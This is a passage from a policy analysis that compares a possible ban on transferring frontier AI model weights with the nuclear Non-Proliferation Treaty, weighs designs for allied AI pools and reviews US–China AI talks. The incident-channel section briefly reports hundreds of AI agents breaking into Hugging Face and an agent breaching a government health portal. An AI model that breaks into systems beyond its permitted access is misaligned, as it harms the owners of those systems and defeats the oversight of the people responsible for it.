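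Under the memo's proposal, each country would contribute money, computing power, data or people and receive rights to the results, perhaps in proportion to its contribution. The memo does not list members or say how votes would be divided. The founders would choose whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or publish them, though the memo assumes licensing for illustration. The aim is guaranteed access that no foreign government could withdraw. The memo concedes that bridge powers would still depend on chips that American companies sell.

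Ward-Jackson and McBride prefer a cheaper fallback. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026), they argue that Europe should keep the people, data and computing power to build a "good enough" model quickly if it lost access to American ones. They call this "AI latency", by analogy with the nuclear latency of countries such as Japan, which could make nuclear weapons fairly quickly but have not done so.

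### What governments had set up by December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no group of governments had announced a joint project to train a frontier model by early December 2026. Allies had hosted access instead, and in June they learned how easily they could lose it.

On 2 June, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, offered European organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that excels at finding flaws in software. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) reports that these organisations included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national. *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026) reports that the department relied on export controls, though lawyers might have doubted that these covered a model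 on American servers. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and a related public model for all its users.

Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while foreign customers waited. It lifted the order around 1 July. According to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, Anthropic planned to extend access to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it. NATO itself was a customer, but no NATO ally had a vote on these decisions.

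Other agreements cover supplies and safety. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists working groups on innovation, adoption and security among the declaration's results, but no joint model. On the same day the Commerce Department issued a rule that, among other things, requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, one of the nine partners.

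Middle powers have also acted without Washington. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) puts the number of countries at 20 and reports that Canada's AI minister has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it. Canada, France and four other governments then signed a "Paris call" with ten AI companies, which promised independent testing and early warnings, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Neither the September call nor the Paris call commits governments to train a model together.

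### A model clause

The clause below is an exercise, and no government has proposed it. It follows the structure of Articles I and II as closely as the subject allows.

> Article A. Each frontier state undertakes not to transfer the weights of a covered model, or control over them, to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly, and not to allow any company under its jurisdiction to do so. It also undertakes not to assist, encourage or induce any other state to train or otherwise acquire a covered model, or control over one.
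>
> Article B. Every other party undertakes not to receive the weights of a covered model, or control over them, from any transferor whatsoever; not to train or otherwise acquire a covered model; and not to seek or receive assistance in training one.

The frontier states are the United States and China. A covered model is one trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's draft. That is about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The NPT has no counterpart to the clause's words about companies, because governments owned all the warheads in the 1960s. The clause, like the NPT, does not define "transfer" or "control". The cases below start from Fisher's July 1966 reading, under which no transfer takes place while Americans keep custody.

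### Hosted access

An allied cybersecurity agency might use an American model on American servers to look for flaws in the software that runs its country's power grid. The clause seems to permit this, since the weights never leave the owner's custody.

The word "control" is harder to satisfy. Under the American definition of March 1966, a nuclear power's consent in advance was not enough. An AI company usually consents in advance, by opening an account and letting the customer decide what to ask and when. If the agency told the model to break into a foreign network, no American official would have to agree at that moment. A company that screens each request and can suspend the account comes closer to the 1966 standard, but the screening is mostly automatic.

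The agency would also get far more use out of the model than any NATO ally got from a warhead. It would use the model every day, whereas German pilots trained to drop a bomb they would use only in a nuclear war.

The ban on assistance raises a different problem, because an AI model can help make another one. The agency's engineers could use a hosted model to write training software or produce training data for their own model. Every hosted account might then count as assistance, unless the treaty limited the word to deliberate help with a covered model.

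The United States has begun to treat remote use as something it can license. Its officials used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November rule departs from that advice by restricting how foreign data centres may use advanced chips to serve Chinese companies. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November. The rule concerns chips rather than models, and its legal basis is open to dispute. But after that rule and the June order, an American negotiator would find it harder to argue that a treaty should not regulate use without possession.

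### Weights abroad under American custody

Anthropic is considering training its models in Australia, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, an aggregator's version of an Australian newspaper report. If it trained a covered model there and only its own cleared staff could reach the weights, the arrangement would resemble keeping American bombs in a guarded store at a German air base. On Fisher's reading, this would not be a transfer, and the clause would permit it.

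Custody would be harder to maintain, however. A bomb can stay in storage until it is needed, but the weights of a working model sit in the memory of thousands of chips while it serves users. The host country would supply the power, the building and probably many of the technicians. Belfield cites a five-level scale of weight security from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. Protection against a hostile state needs the fourth or fifth.

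Under Belfield's second option, the project would send the weights to licensed national companies or agencies, so custody would pass to the ally. The clause would ban that, however well inspectors monitored the licensees. To comply, his partnership could offer only hosted access.

### Joint custody with an American veto

In Forethought's plan, the founding members jointly hold the encrypted weights, and the United States has enough votes to block any major decision. This is the nearest AI equivalent of the Multilateral Force. If an American company handed its weights to the joint body, the body would be a "recipient", and the clause would ban the transfer despite the American veto.

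A government could try to avoid this by leaving ownership with the American company and giving allies only pieces of the key that unlocks the weights. Forethought suggests a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. A computer picks a random curve whose height at zero is the secret key, and gives each member one point on the curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six points determine it, but five give no information about the key. An ally with one point therefore could not unlock the weights alone.

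Whether the United States kept a veto would depend on how the designers divided the key. With nine members and a threshold of six, any six of the other eight could rebuild the key without Washington, whatever the voting rules. To prevent this, the designers could lock the weights with two keys, leave one in American hands and divide only the other. The allies would then share in any decision to release the weights but could not force one.

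A ban copied from Articles I and II would not settle whether such a share counts as control, because the articles leave unclear whether a committee with an American veto has control over a weapon. Dobrynin feared in 1963 that the allies would later press for majority voting. The same concern applies here, although amending Forethought's treaty would normally need American votes. The divided key protects the weights only in storage. A data centre has to unlock them to run the model, and half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States.

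### Joint training with joint ownership

A ban on transfer would not cover a new model that several states trained together, because nobody would have owned it beforehand and so nobody would have transferred it. The planners of the Multilateral Force never faced this case, because their warheads were to come from the American arsenal.

The rest of the clause would prohibit it. Allies that jointly trained a covered model would break Article B, and the United States would break Article A by assisting them. Forethought's project would break both articles, because the organisation itself would own the models.

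The ban might allow a different arrangement, in which the allies only helped pay for an American training run, an American company owned the result, and the allies received hosted access. It would be hard to say that they had trained or acquired anything. Belfield's partnership could take this form, with allied money buying a place in the queue. But allied scientists might join the training team, and they would go home knowing how to train a frontier model. In the 1960s the United States kept warhead design secret from almost all its allies. A joint AI team could hardly work under that kind of secrecy.

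### A pool without either great power

A pool of bridge powers would have no frontier state to receive weights from. If its members had signed the treaty, Article B would still ban the pool, because they would be training a covered model. The closest nuclear precedent is the joint programme with France that American officials feared West Germany might pursue.

If the partners had not signed, only Article A would apply, and it would restrict them through their suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues note that, in practice, access to frontier AI means access to American chips. Selling chips for a covered training run would count as assistance, so the United States would have to stop the sales or break the treaty. China would also have to withhold its own chips.

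Whether the pool's model was covered would depend on how much computation was used to train it. A chip about as fast as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 chips, would need more than three years to reach the threshold of 10²⁷ operations. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. One would need about 290 days, and all five together about two months. Pooling could therefore take European countries over the threshold in a reasonable time, while a single site would struggle. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey caution that nobody has yet shown that the newest methods for training across distant sites work at the scale of the largest models.

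Which arrangements a transfer ban would catch depends heavily on the text it is modeled on. If the drafters had copied the Soviet draft of 1965, which barred allies from taking part in the use of nuclear weapons, hosted access would be the first arrangement banned.

| Design | Nearest case in the 1960s | Clause based on Articles I and II | Clause based on the Soviet draft of 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
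| Hosted access | None | Permitted, with doubts about control and assistance | Banned, because allies take part in use |
| Weights abroad under US custody | US bombs at allied air bases | Permitted | Permitted only if the host cannot use the model |
| Weights held jointly with a US veto | Multilateral Force | Banned if the joint body owns them; unclear if allies hold only parts of a key | Banned |
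| Joint training and ownership | None | Banned as assistance and training | Banned |
| Pool without the US or China | A Franco-German bomb | Banned for members that sign | Banned for members that sign |

### Why weights are not like warheads

The verdict on American custody abroad assumes that the owner would notice a theft, as was true of warheads. If a German officer had taken an American bomb, the Americans would have found one missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn that a copy exists, and other governments are even less likely to find out. The copy is also easy to carry, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

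Recalling weights would fail for the same reason. The United States could withdraw bombs from an allied country and count them on their return. An ally that had received weights could delete its copy, but it could not prove that it had no other. Washington planned to release warheads to its allies once a war began, and it could have taken back any unused ones afterwards. If it made a similar exception for model weights during a crisis, the ally could keep them permanently.

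Copies of a model's weights are less useful without computing power, so the chips could still provide some control. Belfield describes chips that would stop working unless they regularly received a signed approval, and others that would begin a training run only after several parties had agreed. These would do roughly what coded locks did for warheads. But engineers are still developing such features, and a holder of the weights could use older chips that lack them.

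A copy of today's best model will be behind the frontier within months, so a single leak would not make the recipient a lasting equal of the United States or China, as a stolen bomb design might have done. But the copy could still do as much harm as it could on the day of the leak. A transfer ban for weights would therefore need rules on security as well as on deliberate transfer, since a government could keep every promise in Article A and still have the model stolen.

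### Open-weight releases

Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, which gives them to the whole world at once. Nuclear negotiators did not have to consider a state that might do this with its weapons. It is the simplest form of transfer, and the words "to any recipient whatsoever" cover it completely, so a frontier state that allowed a company to publish a covered model would break Article A. Taken literally, Article B would put any other party in breach as soon as one of its public agencies downloaded the file.

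The ban would affect developers unequally. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, which cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trailed the best closed American ones by just over four months. American companies that keep their weights private would give up little, and the ban would remove cheaper competitors. The article quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine but commercial interests also play a large part. A Chinese negotiator could likewise argue that commercial interests are a large part of the reason for the ban.

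The threshold determines how many releases the ban would stop. Abecassis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to frontier performance while spending less, so a capable model might stay below 10²⁷ operations and remain legal to publish. The drafters could lower the threshold or base it on what a model can do. Belfield explains that governments have preferred to count operations because they often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it.

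No threshold would affect models that developers have already published. Licences can restrict their use, as Meta's does for most military purposes, but cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. This matters most to countries outside the two frontier states. Singapore's SEA-LION programme adapts both American and Chinese open-weight models, and Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend it as a pattern for Europe. Under the clause, such programmes could continue with the models they already had and with smaller new ones. If frontier models kept improving, that fallback would become less useful each year, and the same countries would have more reason to train a large model of their own.

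## Where do US–China talks on AI stand, and what has Beijing said about allied blocs?

As of late November 2026, the United States and China were not publicly negotiating limits on AI development, such as a cap on training runs or a ban on transferring model weights. They had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of dangerous incidents, and American officials reported an oral understanding on military uses. Beijing has complained for years about exclusive technology groupings, but it has not said that it would refuse an AI agreement because of them. By contrast, the Soviet Union declared in November 1964 that the Multilateral Force was incompatible with a non-proliferation treaty.

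### The September summit

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The present talks began in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and he and Xi agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, then worked with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, on a channel for AI incidents before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September.

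Each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
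| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention |

The two texts differ in substance only in what they call AI. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve the term for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The Chinese foreign ministry neither adopted the term nor contradicted him. It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Neither text mentions training, computing power, model weights or allies.

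The leaders' remarks were further apart. *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would not open its AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

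The two governments also seem to want different outcomes from the dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that on 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and said that the United Nations should have the central role. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" as well as guard against risks (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Trump, by contrast, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

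### The incident channel

The channel would let one government warn the other when an AI system had done something dangerous, before the other mistook it for an attack. In July, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche makes the point that if agents like these got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

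Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government broadcaster, that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

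Neither government has published a threshold for what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model would qualify. If it did, the channel would also cover leaked weights, which a transfer ban would miss. But a government might be reluctant to tell its main rival that somebody had stolen its best model.

By mid-November the channel was not yet working. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters, the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

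Bessent described the aims of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Besides the warning channel, he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He had earlier suggested they might also discuss runaway agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups.

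Testing before release is the closest any of this comes to a limit on development, but Bessent spoke only of exchanging testing methods. Each government could learn how the other tests its models and still be free to release any model it liked, or to test nothing.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

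The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement issued after the talks contains this agreement.

Bessent's wording varied. In one version, humans must take part in any military decision, which would cover a drone choosing a target. In another, AI may not act alone in major military actions, which might exempt the drone. He then said, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved". A commander could satisfy that version by approving an operation and leaving the rest to machines.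 The 2024 Lima statement was much narrower, but both governments had put it in writing. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with all three versions and does not confirm any of them.

Trump went further and spoke of regulation. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and told reporters that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, also quotes Trump's condition that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The Chinese account does not mention regulations. Bessent separated the military understanding from the race to build better AI, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead".

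Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the US–China relationship could support. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and so has little reason to accept a freeze.

Trump and Bessent have described the talks in more ambitious terms than either government has put in writing, which suggests that the private talks are less ambitious than the public statements. The reverse could still be true, as it was in October 1963, when the Soviet Union was secretly willing to sign a treaty that did not ban the MLF while it kept denouncing the force in public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

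### Beijing's complaint about exclusive groups

China's basic statement on the subject is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. In it, the Chinese government holds that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups "to obstruct other countries from developing AI", and also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercion.

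Beijing objects to groups that obstruct others. On a close reading, its objection would not cover an allied project that only built a model and shared it among its members, but it would cover one that also kept chips from China. Most proposals for an allied pool led by Washington would combine model sharing with chip restrictions, so the objection would apply to them.

The clause on equal rights raises a difficulty for Beijing too. A treaty modelled on Articles I and II would reserve the most powerful models for China and the United States. China has told developing countries for years that they have an equal right to AI, so it could hardly propose such a treaty without explaining why it had changed its position. The Soviet Union had no comparable commitment on nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

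Later plans put more weight on what China would offer. In 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. In July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, probably based in that city. Three days earlier Trump had ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications, to friendly countries. Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, warned the conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He did not name the United States or ask it to cancel anything, and he proposed an organisation that any country could join as the remedy.

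On 15 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners signed their declaration on AI supply chains, which included a promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. At a press conference the next day, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, whether the declaration would affect the meeting between Trump and Xi. According to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai, she said that AI was the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive "small circles". About the summit, she said only that the two sides were in communication.

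Mao's wording was a little broader than the 2023 wording, because she objected to closed groups without limiting the objection to those that obstruct others. But she did not state a condition, although the question had invited her to. The presidents met three days later.

Beijing reacted more sharply to the American chip rule of the same week. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China had some leverage because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. The threat concerned trade, and China did not announce that it would leave the AI dialogue.

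Beijing could more easily use another of its phrases against an allied pool. The September list commits both countries to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang Yi explained that fairness included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a page from a "China Watch" supplement in the Los Angeles Times, not the newspaper's own reporting. Bessent's aim of staying ahead fits badly with that, and a pool that added allied money and computing power to the American lead would fit worse. However, Wang was describing the whole relationship, and his definition did not mention AI or allies.

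### AUKUS

No government has yet created an allied AI pool, so China's response to one is untested. The nearest guide is its reaction to AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Under AUKUS, Britain and the United States, which have nuclear weapons, will help Australia, which has none, to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. A second strand covers AI, autonomous systems and other technologies.

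The submarines will carry conventional weapons, so Articles I and II do not obviously apply. China objected to the fuel, which is weapons-grade uranium. Countries without nuclear weapons normally keep their nuclear material under international inspection, but the standard safeguards agreement lets them withdraw some from inspection for military uses the treaty does not ban, such as submarine reactors. No country had used this exception. Chinese diplomats argued that sending tonnes of this uranium to Australia would create a serious proliferation risk and violate the treaty's object and purpose.

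At the International Atomic Energy Agency, China called on the three countries to revoke their decision. It also wanted a special committee, open to all the agency's members, to examine the legal and technical questions. China asked that the three countries not go ahead, and that the agency not negotiate inspection arrangements with them, until the committee reached agreement.

China got the subject onto the agenda of the agency's board in November 2021 but achieved little else. At the NPT review conference in August 2022, it was ready to accept a final document that, on naval reactors, only noted the importance of open dialogue. Russia alone blocked that document, over its references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The next month, China withdrew a resolution on AUKUS at the agency's general conference after failing to win enough support.

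China also did not hold up other business over the submarines. Xi held a long video meeting with Biden in November 2021, two months after the AUKUS announcement. In January 2022 China joined the other four recognised nuclear powers, including two of the AUKUS partners, in stating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". China therefore made specific demands about AUKUS in the body responsible for inspections, but let its talks with Washington proceed without them.

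### Nuclear sharing in Asia, and the talks that China did suspend

China's warning about nuclear sharing was harsher. In February 2022 Abe Shinzo, a former Japanese prime minister, suggested that Japan discuss an arrangement like NATO's. That August Fu Cong, who led China's delegation to the NPT review conference, called on the United States to withdraw its nuclear weapons from Europe and not deploy them in any other region. He said that an attempt to copy NATO's sharing model in the Asia-Pacific would, when necessary, face "severe countermeasures".

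Fu's statement was a threat of retaliation, not a condition for an agreement. Washington has not tested the threat, because it has not brought nuclear weapons back to Asian allies. Instead, in April 2023, the United States and South Korea announced a Nuclear Consultative Group, in which South Korea discusses American nuclear planning, much as NATO's members do in the Nuclear Planning Group. Beijing criticised the arrangement, but in November 2023, when the group was already meeting, it sent officials to Washington for the first US–China arms control talks in several years.

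China suspended those talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Its spokesman explicitly made their resumption conditional on the United States respecting China's core interests. In August 2022, China had also cancelled or suspended talks with Washington on military contacts, climate change and other subjects after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing is evidently willing to give up useful talks in protest, but in both these cases it was protesting over Taiwan, not allied technology sharing.

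A milder case came in October 2025. On the day he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, Trump announced that he had approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. The Chinese foreign ministry said it hoped the United States and South Korea would fulfil their non-proliferation obligations. The meeting went ahead and produced a trade truce.

China's restraint in these cases is only moderate evidence about what it would do over an AI treaty. Beijing had little to gain by making its talks with Washington depend on AUKUS, since the submarines would not have undermined any agreement then on offer. The Soviet Union protested against the MLF for a year and a half before it made ending the force a condition, and by then Moscow and Washington were discussing the text of a treaty. In 2026 Washington and Beijing have no AI treaty text to negotiate, and there is no allied pool that Beijing could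 ask a treaty to rule out.

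## Would an allied AI pool block a US–China agreement?

There is little direct evidence on this question, so any answer has to be inferred from the conditions that made Soviet opposition effective in 1966 and from researchers' proposals that no government has adopted. A US-led pool seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, because neither Washington nor Beijing now wants the kind of treaty it would obstruct. If both came to want one, much would depend on the pool's design. Beijing could probably accept allies using American models through hosted access, but would find it harder to accept allies holding the weights.

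### Whom Beijing would fear

Moscow could sign the NPT because it feared German control of nuclear weapons more than American control. The treaty allowed thousands of American warheads to stay in Europe under the president's control.

China, unlike the Soviet Union, seems more concerned about the United States than about its allies. It has complained about the American lead and American chip controls, but it has not named an ally whose access to a powerful model would alarm it. Japan is the most likely candidate, because China has threatened countermeasures against nuclear sharing in Asia. That threat concerned American warheads, though, and China has made no comparable threat over Japanese AI.

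If Taiwan's government helped to found an allied AI pool, the dispute over Taiwan's status could block a US–China agreement, whatever the pool's members did with their models. China has already broken off arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island. Belfield counts Taiwan among the partners because it makes the most advanced chips. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) leaves it off the list of founders to make Chinese participation more likely, though it could join later as "Chinese Taipei".

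### Whether Washington would keep its veto

Dobrynin predicted that the allies would pay for the Multilateral Force (MLF) and then demand majority voting. In Forethought's plan, Washington's votes would normally prevent that, but they would not stop six other founders from combining their pieces of the key to the weights, so Dobrynin's worry applies more to the key than to the votes.

American engineers could explain to their Chinese counterparts how the locks on the stored weights work. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for its coded warhead locks (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Those early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. A similar briefing could show Beijing that the allies could not unlock the weights by themselves, but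 it would not prove that nobody had made another copy.

It is also unclear whether China would want Washington to have the only veto. Belfield argues that a rival would be less afraid of a surprise attack from a joint project, because an American president would struggle to secretly persuade allies and companies to support one. The shutdown switches in Forethought's plan are also meant to guard against an American takeover. If Belfield is right, allied power over an AI project might reassure Beijing, whereas German influence over missiles alarmed Moscow. But he is reasoning about how a rival ought to react, and he offers no evidence from China.

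### The missing treaty

By the autumn of 1966 Washington and Moscow both wanted a treaty enough to make concessions for it, which is plainly not true of Washington and Beijing today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a detailed US–China treaty but acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to start discussing how to slow AI development, but warned against expecting a treaty from the September talks. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, observe that China has not publicly set out what it wants from the dialogue, so the Americans have shaped much of the agenda.

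Even small US–China agreements come slowly when no allied pool is involved. In 2024 the two countries stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that this may sound like an easy win, but that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit".

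If Washington formed an allied AI pool and no treaty with China followed, the pool would not necessarily be the cause. In February 2026 an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, rejected a new UN panel on AI, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic (Indiana). She said the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would support "like-minded nations" working together. A government with those views might well build a pool and refuse a treaty for the same reason.

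West Germany held out for a joint nuclear force in the 1960s, but partners in an AI pool might instead push the United States towards an agreement with China. US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the UN panel, as did China and Russia, though a single vote is weak evidence.

*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that AI safety could become a shared interest, as preventing nuclear proliferation was for Washington and Moscow. Opinion may shift that way. In November 2026, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. But Washington and Moscow could name the countries they did not want to have the bomb, while Washington and Beijing have so far agreed mainly that humans should stay in control.

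### What Washington could drop and Beijing could overlook

Johnson could give up the MLF easily because nobody had built any of its ships. An AI pool would also be easy to abandon while it existed only on paper, but would quickly become harder to abandon after that. Forethought wants training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. Belfield's version would be easier to stop, because the members would decide on each new cluster separately, every year or two.

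Moscow could also leave existing arrangements alone. The AI equivalents are hosted access and supply agreements. The best-known supply agreement is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in 2025 to secure chips, minerals and AI models. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. China agreed to the September dialogue with Pax Silica in place, which is the closest parallel to Moscow's tolerance of the dual key, but a dialogue requires much less of Beijing than a treaty would.

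Pax Silica may also become more exclusive. Reuters saw a draft State Department letter telling 35 governments they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Xi had launched such an initiative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July, and Kazakhstan had joined both. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department planned to send it. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". A pool that required its members to leave Chinese organisations would be much closer to the closed circles Beijing objects to than one that only shared costs.

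### How a pool could get in the way

The most serious objection is that a pool would look like a coalition to win the AI race. Belfield expects his partnership to have a clear lead over any rival and to help keep China away from the frontier. He expects China to criticise it, as it criticises the chip controls. Forethought would exclude from AI trade any country that kept training large models without permission. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably see a treaty offered alongside such a pool as a way to make the American lead permanent.

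Forethought proposes inviting China to join, but the shares on offer would give it little power. If China bought all 23 per cent available to later members and received about one more point from the shares reserved for countries in good standing, it would have about 24 per cent of the votes, while blocking a major decision takes more than a third. China would get a share of the profits but would have to give up its independent frontier training.

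Belfield suggests that a rival that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten, so a larger American lead might make China more willing to negotiate. It might equally make China more willing to make threats, and Belfield lists cyberattacks, blockades and military strikes among the possible ones.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary paper, models this choice mathematically. Two competitors do research, some discoveries harm both of them, and whoever first reaches a major breakthrough gains a great deal. The leader can try to pay the laggard to stop competing, but the laggard knows the payments will end once it has fallen too far behind to compete. If the leader shares some discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. When the prize is large, the bargain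 works only if the gap between the competitors is neither too small nor too large.

If this reasoning holds for a pool, allied money and computing power could widen the gap until Washington no longer needed China's consent. But if China now believes it can catch up, as Chris McGuire thinks it does, a somewhat wider gap might make a bargain possible. The model has only two players, so it leaves out allies, and nobody knows how wide the workable range is in practice.

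A pool would also add holders of the technology, and each new site with a copy of the weights would give thieves another target. Belfield rates an allied project as less secure than a purely American one, though more secure than a company. He recalls Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British citizen who spied for Moscow inside the Manhattan Project. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, an online discussion, contains a partial reply: countries in a joint project have less reason to develop, and perhaps publish, frontier models of their own.

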